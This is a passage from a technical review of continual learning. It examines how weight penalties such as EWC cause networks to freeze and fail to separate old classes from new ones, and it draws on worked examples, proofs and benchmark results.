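The slowdown is a fault when a more distant setting of the weights would serve every task but the penalty keeps the weights from reaching it. In the earlier two-weight example, suppose nine tasks have the loss ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² and leave the weights at (½, ½), and the tenth has the loss ½θ₁². The point (0, 1) fits all ten tasks exactly. With λ = 1, the diagonal penalty has stiffness 9 on each weight, so θ₁ moves only from 0.5 to 0.45. After a single earlier task, it would have moved to 0.25. A penalty using the full Hessian would still allow the move to (0, 1), because repeating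 the same loss nine times leaves the same direction unpenalized.

A large λ causes a similar fault. A λ of 100 is correct only if every stored importance is 100 times too small, and importances are rarely all wrong by the same factor. If one weight's importance is right and another's is 100 times too small, λ = 100 corrects the penalty on the second weight but nearly freezes the first. By task 10, the first weight moves 0.11% of the way to the new task's optimum, compared with 10% under joint training.

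### Running out of free weights

A real network has many weights, and a new task can use those that earlier tasks left alone. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, calculated how long these unused weights last in a simple problem, following a derivation in the supplement to Kirkpatrick and colleagues' EWC paper. Each task is one random string of bits that the network must learn to match with a random yes-or-no answer. The string passes through M units with fixed random weights, and only the output weights learn. Each task gives every output weight an importance of 1/M, so each weight's total importance after t tasks is t/M.

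Under a diagonal penalty, training on pattern t corrects a share 1/(1 + t/M) of the network's error on it, where M is the number of units. With 100 units, that is 91% for the tenth pattern, 50% for the hundredth and 9% for the thousandth. The share becomes roughly proportional to 1/t only when tasks far outnumber units. The earlier decline is avoidable, since 100 random units can generally fit 100 random patterns exactly. It happens because the diagonal penalty resists weight changes in every direction, including those that no old pattern uses.

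Raghunathan and colleagues address this by letting the network grow. Their method adds units to a layer when nearly all of its units already produce independent patterns of activity and most of its weights matter for the current task by the standard of past importances. The new units start with zero outgoing weights, so they don't change what the network computes, and with zero importance, so they are free to learn. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in the pattern problem, the old weights then stay exactly where they were and the new ones learn each new pattern.

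They tested this on domain-incremental versions of MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers. Accuracy after the last task, in per cent, was:

| Network | Weights, permuted MNIST | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Split MNIST, two labels, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, small | 12,900 | 41.9 | 72.1 |
| EWC, medium | 26,400 | 56.5 | 71.2 |
| EWC, large | 54,900 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| EWC, growing | about 49,200 | 79.4 | 73.9 |

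Network width matters a great deal when every task needs its own first-layer weights, as each new pixel shuffling does, but hardly at all when tasks can share them. Width made little difference on split MNIST, or in a test on features from an already trained image network, where widening the trainable layers from 128 to 1,024 units left EWC's accuracy between 84.7% and 85.4%.

A longer run trained three networks on 50 shufflings. The first had two fixed layers of 32 units, a size chosen as if five shufflings were expected. The second started at that size and grew. The third was fixed at 75 and 32 units, about the size the growing network reached. All three lost accuracy as tasks accumulated, and the small fixed network lost it fastest. The growing network overtook the larger fixed one within ten tasks and finished with the highest accuracy, about 48%.

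To track the freezing, Raghunathan and colleagues counted effective plastic parameters, the sum of 1/(1 + λF̃ᵢ) over all weights, where F̃ᵢ is the stored importance. A free weight counts as 1 and a frozen one as nearly 0. Each term is the share from the one-weight example, so the count assumes that the new task's loss has curvature 1 in every weight. If the real curvature is 0.01, a weight with λF̃ = 1 counts as half free but moves only 1% of the way to the new task's optimum. The count fell in all three networks, most slowly in the growing one. In a run of 100 tasks, most weights in the fixed networks eventually became locked, defined as a share below 10%. A larger starting size only delayed this.

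These runs are weaker evidence for the 1/t law than they appear. The derivation adds up importances, but the experiments use a running average of 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the new. Because the average starts at zero, a weight given the same importance by every task would reach only 65% of its full penalty after ten tasks and level off after about 50. The fall to 48% also mixes lost plasticity with forgetting and limited capacity, since 75 units may be too few for 50 shufflings however the network is trained. Training a network of the same size on all the shufflings at once would help separate these causes.

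### Ten tasks and a hundred

Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026), in *MEAL*, compared sequence lengths in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. They trained pairs of agents to cook and deliver soup in a video game, with a new kitchen layout for each task. A score of 1 equals the estimated best that one agent could do alone, so a cooperating pair can score higher. The network always received the identity of the current kitchen and had a separate output head for each one. The penalty applied only to the shared layers.

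On the easiest kitchens, the average scores over all tasks at the end of training were:

| Number of tasks | EWC | Online EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.45 |

After ten tasks, the two methods looked equal. EWC's total over all kitchens (its average times the number of tasks) is 16 after ten, 20 after twenty and 23 after a hundred. The runs are separate, so this is rough, but it suggests that the last 80 kitchens together added about 3 points under EWC, compared with about 113 under online EWC.

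In the 20-task runs, EWC was not forgetting, but it had stopped learning. Its forgetting score was 0.02, close to the best possible. Its forward transfer, which compares how fast the agents learn each new kitchen with how fast fresh agents learn it, was −0.58, so they learned more slowly. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes that part, scored 1.75 on the same 20 kitchens with the same kind of network. The network therefore had room for good solutions to all the kitchens, but EWC's penalty kept the weights from reaching them.

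In Tomilin and colleagues' experiment, online EWC differs from EWC in two ways. It fades old penalties, and it uses a single penalty instead of separate ones. They attribute its advantage to fading, which is the obvious explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. They also list one fixed λ for EWC, 10¹¹, and a smaller value might have let it learn more tasks, with somewhat worse performance on the early ones.

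Networks can also lose plasticity without a penalty. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with no protection against forgetting on the same ten kitchens ten times over. The agents' reward during training fell by about 20% on average compared with the first pass, and the fraction of inactive units rose from 41% to 51%. Researchers therefore need to compare a penalised network with an unpenalised one trained on the same tasks before they blame the penalty for slow learning late in a sequence.

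### How a frozen network can score well

A network that learns nothing new has nothing new to forget, so its forgetting score is excellent. Its average accuracy can also be good. Suppose a class-incremental sequence begins with 50 classes and adds five tasks of ten classes each. A network that reaches 80% on the first 50 classes and then freezes has a final accuracy of 40% and an average incremental accuracy of 56%. A network with no protection that gets only the last ten classes right, at 90%, has a final accuracy of 9%. The frozen network scores much higher, although it cannot recognise any class introduced after the first task.

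Peire and colleagues studied brain recordings from two datasets, DREAMER with 23 people and SEED with 15. They treated each person as a task and kept some people out of training. They compared plain training with online EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses. Under all three penalties, the weights changed much less with each successive person.

A network may change less because it has frozen or because it has already learned what people have in common. The accuracies support the first explanation. Backward transfer, the change in accuracy on earlier people since the network trained on them, improved from −52 points with plain training to −24 with EWC on DREAMER, and from −30 to −14 on SEED. Final accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 34.9% on DREAMER and stayed at about 52% on SEED. These figures imply that accuracy on each person immediately after training was lower with EWC than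 with plain training, at about 58% instead of 79% on DREAMER and 65% instead of 80% on SEED. Most of the apparent gain in memory came from the network learning less about each person to begin with.

Peire and colleagues also measured forward transfer, which in their study means accuracy on people the network has not yet trained on, relative to an untrained network. No penalty improved it significantly. For EWC the p-values were 0.69 on DREAMER and 0.18 on SEED, but with five random seeds, only a large gain would have been detectable. On DREAMER, which has four emotion classes, accuracy on held-out people was around chance with or without a penalty, so there was little shared knowledge to protect.

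The results also depended on the order of the training people. On SEED, the score for one held-out person ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 under EWC across five orderings. Peire and colleagues attribute this to training on the early people locking in the weights, but scores under plain training also ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, so the penalty can account for only part of the variation.

Raghunathan and colleagues' count of locked weights gives some indication of whether a network has frozen, but its accuracy on each new task just after training is a more direct test, preferably compared with that of an unpenalised network. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple version of this test. The researchers trained networks to recognise hand gestures from electrical signals in the forearm muscles, one person after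 another, and averaged the training accuracy over the last ten people. They treated any network below 60% as frozen, regardless of its other scores.

The threshold shows that a network isn't learning, but not why. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented the signals in time order instead of shuffling them, the same measure fell to between 27% and 45% because the network collapsed into predicting the most common class.

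### Choosing λ for a sequence of unknown length

In the one-weight example, λ = 1 is correct for a sequence of any length. Problems arise when someone tunes λ on a short sequence to compensate for errors in the penalty and then uses the same value on a long one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tuned λ on muscle signals from six people, and the value did not suit the full sequence of 27. A summed penalty contains five earlier penalties at the last of six tasks and 26 at the last of 27, so the same λ makes it about five times as stiff. The largest λ that kept the network learning to the end was 30, which was too weak to protect much. Over the 27 people, one of their two network types forgot 16.8 points under EWC and 17.6 with no protection, and the other forgot 16.2 under EWC and 21.2 with no protection. Replay, which stored up to 10,000 short stretches of signal, cut forgetting to about 5 points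 in both.

They cite a theoretical argument for why a fixed λ fails. Kim (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, treats training as the motion of a particle that random jolts must push out of a valley, and the penalty makes the valley walls higher with each task. The time needed to learn task n then grows as

$$\tau(n)\sim\tau_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\bar F}{2T_0}(n-1)\right)$$

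where F̄ is the average importance and T₀ the strength of the random jolts. If λF̄/2T₀ is 0.1, a task that follows ten others takes 2.7 times as long as the first, and one that follows a hundred takes about 22,000 times as long. This is far worse than the 1/t slowdown. Kim proposes checking it by counting the training steps that each new task needs to reach a fixed performance, which would also be a good test for freezing.

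Kim proposes making λ inversely proportional to the number of tasks, so that the total penalty stops growing. This lets the network learn new tasks again, but it can also make it forget old ones. In the one-weight example, setting λ to 1/(t − 1) lets every new task move the weight halfway to that task's optimum. The first task's influence then halves with each new task, and after ten tasks it is 0.2%, compared with 10% under joint training.

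In practice, too small a λ also lets old tasks drift. *Decision-Focused Continual Learning for Seaport Power-Logistics Scheduling* (2025) tested values from 0.00001 to 10 on six port scheduling tasks. It scored each network by regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Small values left regret close to its level with no protection. Large values raised it again, because the network adapted badly to the later tasks. Peire and colleagues found a similar pattern on the brain signals, where accuracy peaked at a middling λ. A moderate range of values worked in the port study, but six tasks are too few to show whether that range moves as the sequence grows.

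Results for linear regression suggest that longer task sequences need a stronger penalty. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, studied a uniform penalty that measures distance from the latest weights and does not accumulate. They assumed that each task's best weights are scattered at random around a shared average. They proved that the best fixed penalty strength, λ, for T tasks grows in proportion to T/ln T, so 100 tasks need a λ about five times as large as ten tasks do. They suggest tuning λ on a few tasks and scaling it up to the planned length, and they found similar behaviour in a small neural network trained on digits.

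Karpel and colleagues raise λ for longer task sequences while Kim lowers it, partly because their penalties differ. Karpel and colleagues use a uniform penalty, which stays equally stiff unless λ grows, whereas Kim uses EWC, whose penalty stiffens automatically as importances are summed over tasks. They also have different goals. Karpel and colleagues minimise the average error over all tasks, which requires each new task to count for less, as in joint training, while Kim wants new tasks to stay quick to learn. When tasks conflict, no λ can achieve both. Karpel and colleagues also proved that if the tasks' best weights differ, the average error under any fixed λ eventually rises as more tasks arrive.

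Stiffness can be useful even when the tasks do not conflict. In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) assumed that one setting of the weights fits every task exactly and that tasks arrive in random order. With a fixed λ proportional to ln k − 1, the worst-case error after k tasks falls almost as fast as 1/k. With a λ that increases during the sequence, it falls as 1/k, the best possible rate. The best proven rate without a penalty is 1/k^¼. Both choices of λ depend on k, so the number of tasks must be known in advance.

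Online EWC offers a practical alternative in the MEAL results, where it kept the same λ and fading factor from 10 tasks to 100 and lost only 6% of its score. But by the hundredth task, the first task's importance has faded to about 0.003% of its original value, so the early kitchens can only have stayed playable because the kitchens don't conflict or because they have separate output heads. Pretrained networks may also be less sensitive to λ. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) tested values from 10 to 10¹⁰ on such networks and concluded that one value could serve several datasets.

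### Rigidity and the loss of old classes

None of the long sequences requires the network to choose among a growing set of classes. The networks trained by Raghunathan and colleagues and by Peire and colleagues had the same labels in every task. In MEAL, each kitchen had its own output head, and removing the separate heads cut scores to roughly a third. These runs therefore show whether protected weights can still change, but not whether a network can distinguish classes from different tasks.

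A rigid network still performs well on its earliest tasks but fails on the newest. If a class-incremental network instead recognises its newest classes well and loses the old ones, rigidity is not the cause, and loosening the penalty will not bring the old classes back.

The muscle-signal study includes a short class-incremental test of this kind, with three sets of 12, 17 and 23 gestures learned in turn by one person's network. The networks trained with EWC all passed the check for freezing. Their forgetting, in percentage points, was nevertheless close to that of networks with no protection:

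| Network type | No protection | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGRN | 23.9 | 22.0 | 1.8 |
| LSTM | 24.5 | 28.5 | 2.3 |

HGRN and LSTM are both recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set λ at 30 for the sequence of 27 people, and a larger value might have worked for three tasks.

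## Why protected weights do not separate old classes from new ones

Rigidity could not explain why the networks in the muscle-signal test forgot their old gestures. Another explanation, from Lesort, Stoian and Filliat's *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019), is that a penalty can only preserve what the network has already learned, and in a class-incremental sequence the network never learns to compare an old image with a new class.

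### The missing comparison

The body of a classifier turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features, and the output head has one vector Aₖ for each class k. The score of class k is the dot product φ(x) · Aₖ, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The network classifies x correctly if x's true class has the highest score.

Training on task 1 makes these comparisons come out right among task 1's classes. Lesort and colleagues then assume that the penalty preserves all of them perfectly while the network learns task 2, which is more than real penalties achieve. But to choose among all classes, the network also needs the following for every old input xᵢ of class i and every new class j:

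$$\phi(x_i)\cdot A_i > \phi(x_i)\cdot A_j$$

The right-hand side combines an old input, xᵢ, with a new output vector, Aⱼ. Training can never compute this score, because Aⱼ does not exist during task 1 and xᵢ is no longer available during task 2. No term in the loss depends on the score, so the inequality may still hold when training ends, but only by chance.

The learned features can also fail to separate old classes from new ones. Lesort's doctoral thesis *Continual Learning* (2020) describes a network that learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour solves both tasks, so the network has no reason to learn what distinguishes a white cat from a white dog. A penalty that perfectly preserves the network's response to colour does not help it tell the two apart.

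The thesis also gives a geometric proof. For any bounded set of points, infinitely many planes have the whole set on one side. Without access to a second set, it is impossible to tell which of those planes separates the two. Lesort counts a model of the old data as access to it, so the proof does not apply to methods that store a description of what old images look like. It applies to weight penalties because they record which weights mattered, not what the old inputs were.

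### Four points and four vectors

Lesort and colleagues illustrate the argument with a linear classifier whose features are simply the two coordinates of each input. Task 1 contains X0 = (−1, 1) and X1 = (1, 1), and training gives classes 0 and 1 the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Task 2 contains X2 = (0, −2) and X3 = (−3, −2), and classes 2 and 3 get the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The vectors for classes 0 and 1 do not change at all, so protection is perfect. The scores are:

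| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Class 3 |
| X1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Class 2 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | Classes 0 and 1, tied |
| X3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | Class 0 |

Each task is solved when only its own classes are compared. X0 scores 1 for class 0 and −1 for class 1, and X2 scores −4 for class 2 and −6 for class 3. But Lesort and colleagues point out that when all the classes are compared, X0 is assigned to class 3, where it scores 4, instead of class 0, where it scores 1. The other three points are misclassified too.

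The second coordinate would separate the tasks, because it is 1 for both old points and −2 for both new ones. But it does not help tell apart the two classes within either task, and the old vectors give it a weight of 0. The task 2 data constrain only the difference between the two new scores, and the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3) happen to give higher scores to points with a positive second coordinate, which only the old points have.

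All four points can be classified correctly without changing the old vectors. If classes 2 and 3 had the vectors (1, −2) and (−1, −1), the four points would score 1, 1, 4 and 5 for their own classes, higher than for any other class. But task 2's data is not enough to determine this solution, even if training also requires the new points to score higher for their own classes than for the old ones, as most real code does. That requirement rules out the vectors in the example, since X2 and X3 score higher for old classes, but it allows (0, −1) and (−3, 0). These vectors classify X2 and X3 correctly against all four classes, yet they still misclassify X0 as class 3, which scores 3 against 1 for the correct class.

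### Which comparisons training covers

In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) generalize this argument. They prove that a classifier's loss can be rewritten as a sum of losses over all pairs of classes. Training task by task reduces only the losses for pairs from the same task. They call the resulting errors between classes from different tasks "task confusion" and object to calling them forgetting, because the network never learned to tell those classes apart.

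Their account leaves out a detail that affects which way the errors go. In the usual setup, which *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) calls the "standard way", the softmax covers every class seen so far. A new image therefore does compete against the old classes, and the network learns that half of the comparison. Split MNIST has 90 comparisons between a digit's images and a rival digit's output:

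| Images of | Rival output from | Number | Softmax over all classes seen | Softmax over new classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any digit | The same task | 10 | Trained | Trained |
| A newer digit | An earlier task | 40 | Trained | Never trained |
| An older digit | A later task | 40 | Never trained | Never trained |

With the usual softmax, a rule such as "always prefer the newest classes" gets the 40 comparisons in the middle row right and the 40 in the last row wrong, and there are no data for the last row to correct it.

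### How new images push old scores down

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class k is pₖ − yₖ, as in Liu and Chang's analysis of importance. On a new image, yₖ is 0 for every old class, so the gradient is pₖ, which is always positive. Each step therefore lowers the old scores. If the new image has features h and an old image has features h′, one step with learning rate η changes the old image's score for old class k by

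$$-\eta\, p_k\, (h\cdot h')$$

An image from an old class gets a lower score whenever the features of the old and new classes overlap. *Label Mapping Neural Networks with Response Consolidation for Class Incremental Learning* (2019) calls this effect "softmax suppression".

Some overlap is almost guaranteed, because most output heads have a bias, a number added to each class's score whatever the input. Suppose there are two old and two new classes, all four score 0 on new images, and training changes only the biases, with a learning rate of 0.1. At first each step lowers the old biases by 0.025 and raises the new ones by 0.025. The steps shrink as the old probabilities fall, but the gap reaches 4 after about 575 steps, or about six passes through a split MNIST task in batches of 128. An old image that had scored 4 for its own class and 0 for the new ones then scores no higher for its own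 class than for the new ones. In a real network the other weights change too, so the old probabilities fall sooner and the biases move less, but the output vectors shift in the same direction along shared features.

Preserving the old loss does not prevent this. During task 1 the softmax covered only the old classes, so the old loss depends only on the differences between their scores. If an image's scores for the two old classes are 4 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 98.2%. Lowering both scores by 5 leaves that probability unchanged, but any new class with a score of 0 now wins. EWC's diagonal penalizes this change slightly, by 0.44 at λ = 1, because it treats the two biases separately, an approximation error that happens to help. A larger λ would hold the old biases in place, but the new outputs have no stored importance and can still rise freely, as in the four-point example.

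The obvious remedy is to leave the old classes out of the softmax while training on new images. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes this as the "labels trick", which computes the loss over only the classes in the current batch, so the old output vectors receive no gradient. *SS-IL* (2020) uses a related method with separate softmaxes for old and new classes, but it also stores old images.

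Without old images, leaving out the old classes removes the push but also stops new images from competing against old classes. The untrained comparisons on split MNIST go from 40 to 80. If a task has only one class, nothing trains at all, since a softmax over one class always gives a probability of 1 and the loss is zero from the start. Khademi Nori and Kim measured the trade in class-incremental tests, with these final accuracies in per cent:

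| Training | Split MNIST | CIFAR-10, five tasks | CIFAR-100, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.9 | 18.7 | 8.0 |
| EWC | 19.9 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| Labels trick | 33.0 | 19.2 | 23.4 |
| Joint training | 98.2 | 82.1 | 54.1 |

The trick did better than EWC on all three benchmarks without protecting any weights in the body of the network. But the gain on CIFAR-10 was negligible, and accuracy on split MNIST was still 65 points below joint training, so the downward push is only part of the problem.

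### Testing with and without the task's name

Lesort and colleagues tested their argument on a sequence of three datasets with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST). Each network made five passes through each dataset. In the "single-head" version, the network had to choose among all 30 classes. In the "multi-head" version, it had a separate head for each dataset, and the tester specified which dataset each image came from, so the network chose among only ten classes.

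The comparison included plain training, EWC, Kronecker-factored EWC, and orthogonal gradient descent, which restricts the direction of each update instead of adding a penalty. The replay baseline stored 100 images per class and drew old and new classes equally often. The stored images for the first 20 classes take up about 1.6 megabytes.

The methods that protect weights did much better than plain training with separate heads, but hardly better with the shared head. The Kronecker version was somewhat ahead of the others, but its lead was unstable and it remained far below replay, which did well with both kinds of head. Lesort and colleagues also plotted the features of 200 test images in two dimensions, and only the replay network's features formed clearly separate groups for the three datasets.

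The penalty strengths in this comparison (1,000 for EWC and 10 for the Kronecker version) were chosen to do well with separate heads and then reused for the shared head, where other values might have done better. Lesort's thesis partly addresses this problem with an earlier version of the experiment, which selected the best of eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 1,000, for each model and then ran five random seeds. The penalties still did much worse without the task's name, and the networks forgot the first dataset almost as soon as they began training on the second.

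In another condition in the thesis, all three datasets share the labels 0 to 9, so a digit 0 and the first type of clothing count as the same class. All ten outputs exist from the start, and no comparison between an old image and a new output is missing. The penalties still worked poorly, which Lesort attributes to the features having to change for each dataset. Missing comparisons are therefore not the only reason that penalties fail on this sequence, and the changing features probably also cause some of the loss with the shared head.

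*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) separates the two kinds of error more cleanly. Networks learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 with a shared head of ten outputs. When the networks could choose only among the old digits, EWC scored 84.4% on old images. When they could choose among all ten, they classified 98.7% of the same images as new digits. EWC had preserved most of the network's ability to tell the old digits apart, but that ability was of almost no use once the new digits were also options.

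Errors in the unprotected comparisons also favor the newest task, as the one-sided training predicts. De Haan and colleagues found that models trained with weight penalties gave nearly all the output probability to the newest task, while accuracy on earlier tasks was close to zero. Their own method, which does not use replay, wrongly assigned some images to earlier tasks and others to later ones, and it substantially narrowed the gap to replay.

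*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* reports that a penalty on the network's outputs, aimed at the directions that separate old classes from new ones, cut the share of old images misclassified as new digits from 100% to 0%. A network that never chose a new digit would also score 0%, so the figure needs to be considered alongside accuracy on the new digits. Still, the result suggests that the argument applies to penalties on weights, not to all penalties.

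### The Bayesian reply

Bayes' rule seems to contradict this. According to the derivation of EWC, the exact posterior after task 1 is enough to recover the joint-training answer, which would mean that the comparisons between old and new classes are not missing.

Whether the loss on old classes contains information about new ones depends on which classes the softmax covered during task 1. If it covered only the old classes, the old loss does not involve the new outputs, so even an exact record of it contains nothing about them. But a network can have outputs for all future classes from the start, with a softmax that covers all of them. Training on old images then lowers the scores of the unused outputs, and an exact record of this loss would rise steeply if a new class's score rose on an old image. Lesort and colleagues show that this information is missing, but they assume that the new output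 does not exist during task 1, which is false in this setup.

EWC does not keep an exact record, though. It keeps a quadratic approximation, and the approximation loses this information almost entirely. Suppose a new class has a probability of p = 0.001 on some old image. If training on task 2 raises that class's score by Δ, the real loss on the image rises by

$$\ln\!\left(1-p+p\,e^{\Delta}\right)$$

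while the quadratic term with the exact Fisher information predicts ½p(1 − p)Δ².

| Rise in the new class's score | Its probability on the old image | Real rise in the loss | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 28.8% | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 74.9% | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 3.14 | 0.05 |

At a rise of 8, the network assigns the old image to the new class, yet the penalty has barely increased. The curvature at the anchor is tiny because the new class has very little probability there. A λ of about 43 would make the prediction correct at this one point, but it would overprotect other weights, as usual.

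The empirical Fisher is worse. It squares the gradient, which for this output is just p, and predicts a rise of 0.00003. The repaired importance measures described earlier do much better here, although their inventors had a different problem in mind. Suppose the network has ten outputs, and the nine wrong ones each have a probability of 0.001. At λ = 1 the measures compare as follows:

| Importance measure | Importance of the new class's score | Predicted rise in the loss when the score rises by 8 |
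|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 0.000001 | 0.00003 |
| Exact Fisher | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Improved empirical Fisher, undamped | 0.011 | 0.36 |
| Reversed scores | 0.012 | 0.40 |
| Real loss | | 1.38 |

Wiest notes that forgetting an old example later can be harmful even when its loss is small now. A class that the network has yet to learn is an extreme case. It starts with a very negative score on old images, and only that score keeps the network from assigning those images to the new class. Liu and Chang's complaint that protecting very negative scores is redundant therefore holds only while those scores stay where they are.

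It is unclear how close a better approximation could come in practice. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples weights from the posterior without assuming it is Gaussian. The researchers fitted a flexible distribution to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task, but this still failed to prevent forgetting. Because the fitted distribution is itself an approximation, the result is evidence that the posterior is hard to pass on, not that Bayes' rule is wrong. The paper also gives simple examples where exact inference performs badly because the model does not match how the data arose.

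### How much a learner has to remember

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what any method would need to avoid all forgetting. They start with a criterion, such as an average error below some limit. Each task has a set of weight settings that meet the criterion, and an optimal learner always ends up at a setting that meets it for every task so far.

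The first two-weight example shows why this takes a lot of memory. Any weights with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fit task 1 exactly, and task 2 left (0, 2) as the only setting that fits both. A different second task, with input (0, 1) and target 0, would have left only (2, 0), and other tasks would leave other points. To handle every possible next task, a learner must be able to reconstruct the whole line, so one that keeps only the point (1, 1) will sometimes fail.

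Knoblauch and colleagues proved that this holds generally. An optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one setting from every group of still-acceptable settings. Two settings belong to the same group if they are acceptable for exactly the same tasks. They call this ability "perfect memory", though it does not mean storing the data. In the two-weight example, the anchor describes the line completely when combined with the full Hessian, but not with the diagonal alone. For a deep classifier, the acceptable set has no simple shape, and nobody has a short exact description of it.

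The theorem's main condition is that, for any setting of the weights, some finite series of tasks could rule out every setting outside its group. Knoblauch and colleagues expect this to hold unless the range of possible tasks is very narrow. Real sequences may be that narrow, since classifying photographs of animals does not require arbitrary weights. In *Memory bounds for continual learning*, Peng, Chen and Papadimitriou used a different method to prove a related result, that any continual learner needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. EWC keeps only two running totals per weight, so its memory does not grow. Both results concern the worst case, so a learner with less memory may still do well on a particular benchmark.

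In the 2020 paper, Knoblauch and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that optimal continual learning is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly), even for linear models with a limit on each example's error. But if the learner keeps the old examples, the linear case only requires finding weights that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming does efficiently. The problem may still be hard for deep networks.

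One explanation for why replay beats weight penalties draws on the memory theorem. Stored examples approximately describe the acceptable set, while a penalty amounts to a strong assumption about where the acceptable sets of different tasks overlap. This is reasonable, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the theorem applies just as well when the tester names the task, and penalties do far better in that condition. The missing comparisons between old and new classes account for the difference.

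Some methods need neither the missing comparisons nor stored old images. A generative classifier learns a separate description of each class and assigns an image to the class whose description fits it best, so it never trains one class against another. In Khademi Nori and Kim's tests on split MNIST, streaming linear discriminant analysis, which describes each class by its average features and a measure of spread shared by all classes, reached 87.3% accuracy. A classifier with a small generative model for each class reached 93.8%, and EWC reached 19.9%. Both generative classifiers store something for every class, so their memory use grows as classes are added.

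### When the comparisons already hold

Lesort and colleagues write that if the comparison between an old input and a new class is not already true when the new task starts, "the learning algorithms can not change it". Taken literally, this is too strong, because training moves the new output vectors and can make the comparison true or false by accident. Their premises imply only that no term in the loss trains the model to make it true. If it is true at the start and training does not disturb it, the failure need not occur.

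Training on new images changes an old image's score in proportion to h · h′, the overlap between its features and those of the new images, so the score does not change when the overlap is zero. Suppose old images have the features (1, 0), new ones have (0, 1), and the head has no biases. Steps on new images then change only the second entry of each output vector. That entry is multiplied by zero for old images, so their scores stay the same. If the new output vectors start at zero, an old image that scores 4 for its own class still scores 0 for every new class after any amount of training.

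This requires features that separate the classes before the network has seen them and that stay fixed while it learns. Training a small network from random weights on two digits at a time does nothing to encourage such features, but a network already trained on a large and varied image collection may have them. Khademi Nori and Kim's theorem allows for the same exception, because it applies only if the weights that minimise the loss within tasks differ from those that minimise the loss over all pairs of classes.

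Lesort and colleagues did not extend the exception to pretrained networks. They predicted that a pretrained classifier would forget its earlier classes when trained on new ones without the original data or stored importances. That prediction concerns a network with no penalty, and their premises do not determine what happens when a network has both good features and a penalty that keeps them in place.

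## How accuracy falls when the same classes are split into more tasks

A network that never learns to compare old classes with new ones should do worse when the same classes are split into more tasks, because it trains on fewer classes at a time. Researchers have tested this by splitting 100 or 200 image classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, training a randomly initialized network on the tasks in sequence, and then testing it on all the classes together.

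### The score of a network that knows one task

A network that remembers only the last of T equal tasks can classify at most 1/T of the test images correctly. This limits its final accuracy to 20% for five tasks, 10% for ten and 5% for twenty. The same limit applies to a network that learned the first task and nothing after it, so a score near it is not enough to identify which task the network remembers.

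The final accuracy A also limits the network's possible accuracy on the older classes, which make up a share 1 − 1/T of the test. That accuracy lies between (A − 100/T)/(1 − 1/T), if the network gets all of the last task right, and A/(1 − 1/T), if it gets none of it right. For example, a final accuracy of 30% after ten tasks means between 22% and 33% on the first nine.

### Split digits

*Three scenarios for continual learning* gave an early and clear picture of this with split MNIST. The same small network faced the test under all three conditions, with 20 runs per method. Final accuracies, in per cent, were:

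| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| Replay of generated digits | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

When the network was told which task each image came from, the penalties came close to matching joint training. In the class-incremental test, all three stayed at 20%, the highest accuracy possible for a network that knows only one task. Poor tuning does not explain this. The researchers tried values of λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual and chose the best by accuracy on the test images of every task, which favours the penalties. Storing one image per class gave higher accuracy than any of the three.

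The penalties preserved slightly more accuracy on permuted MNIST when the network had to identify both the digit and the pixel permutation. After ten tasks, EWC reached 25.0% accuracy and online EWC 33.9%, compared with 17.3% for no protection and 97.6% for joint training.

### Three collections of photographs

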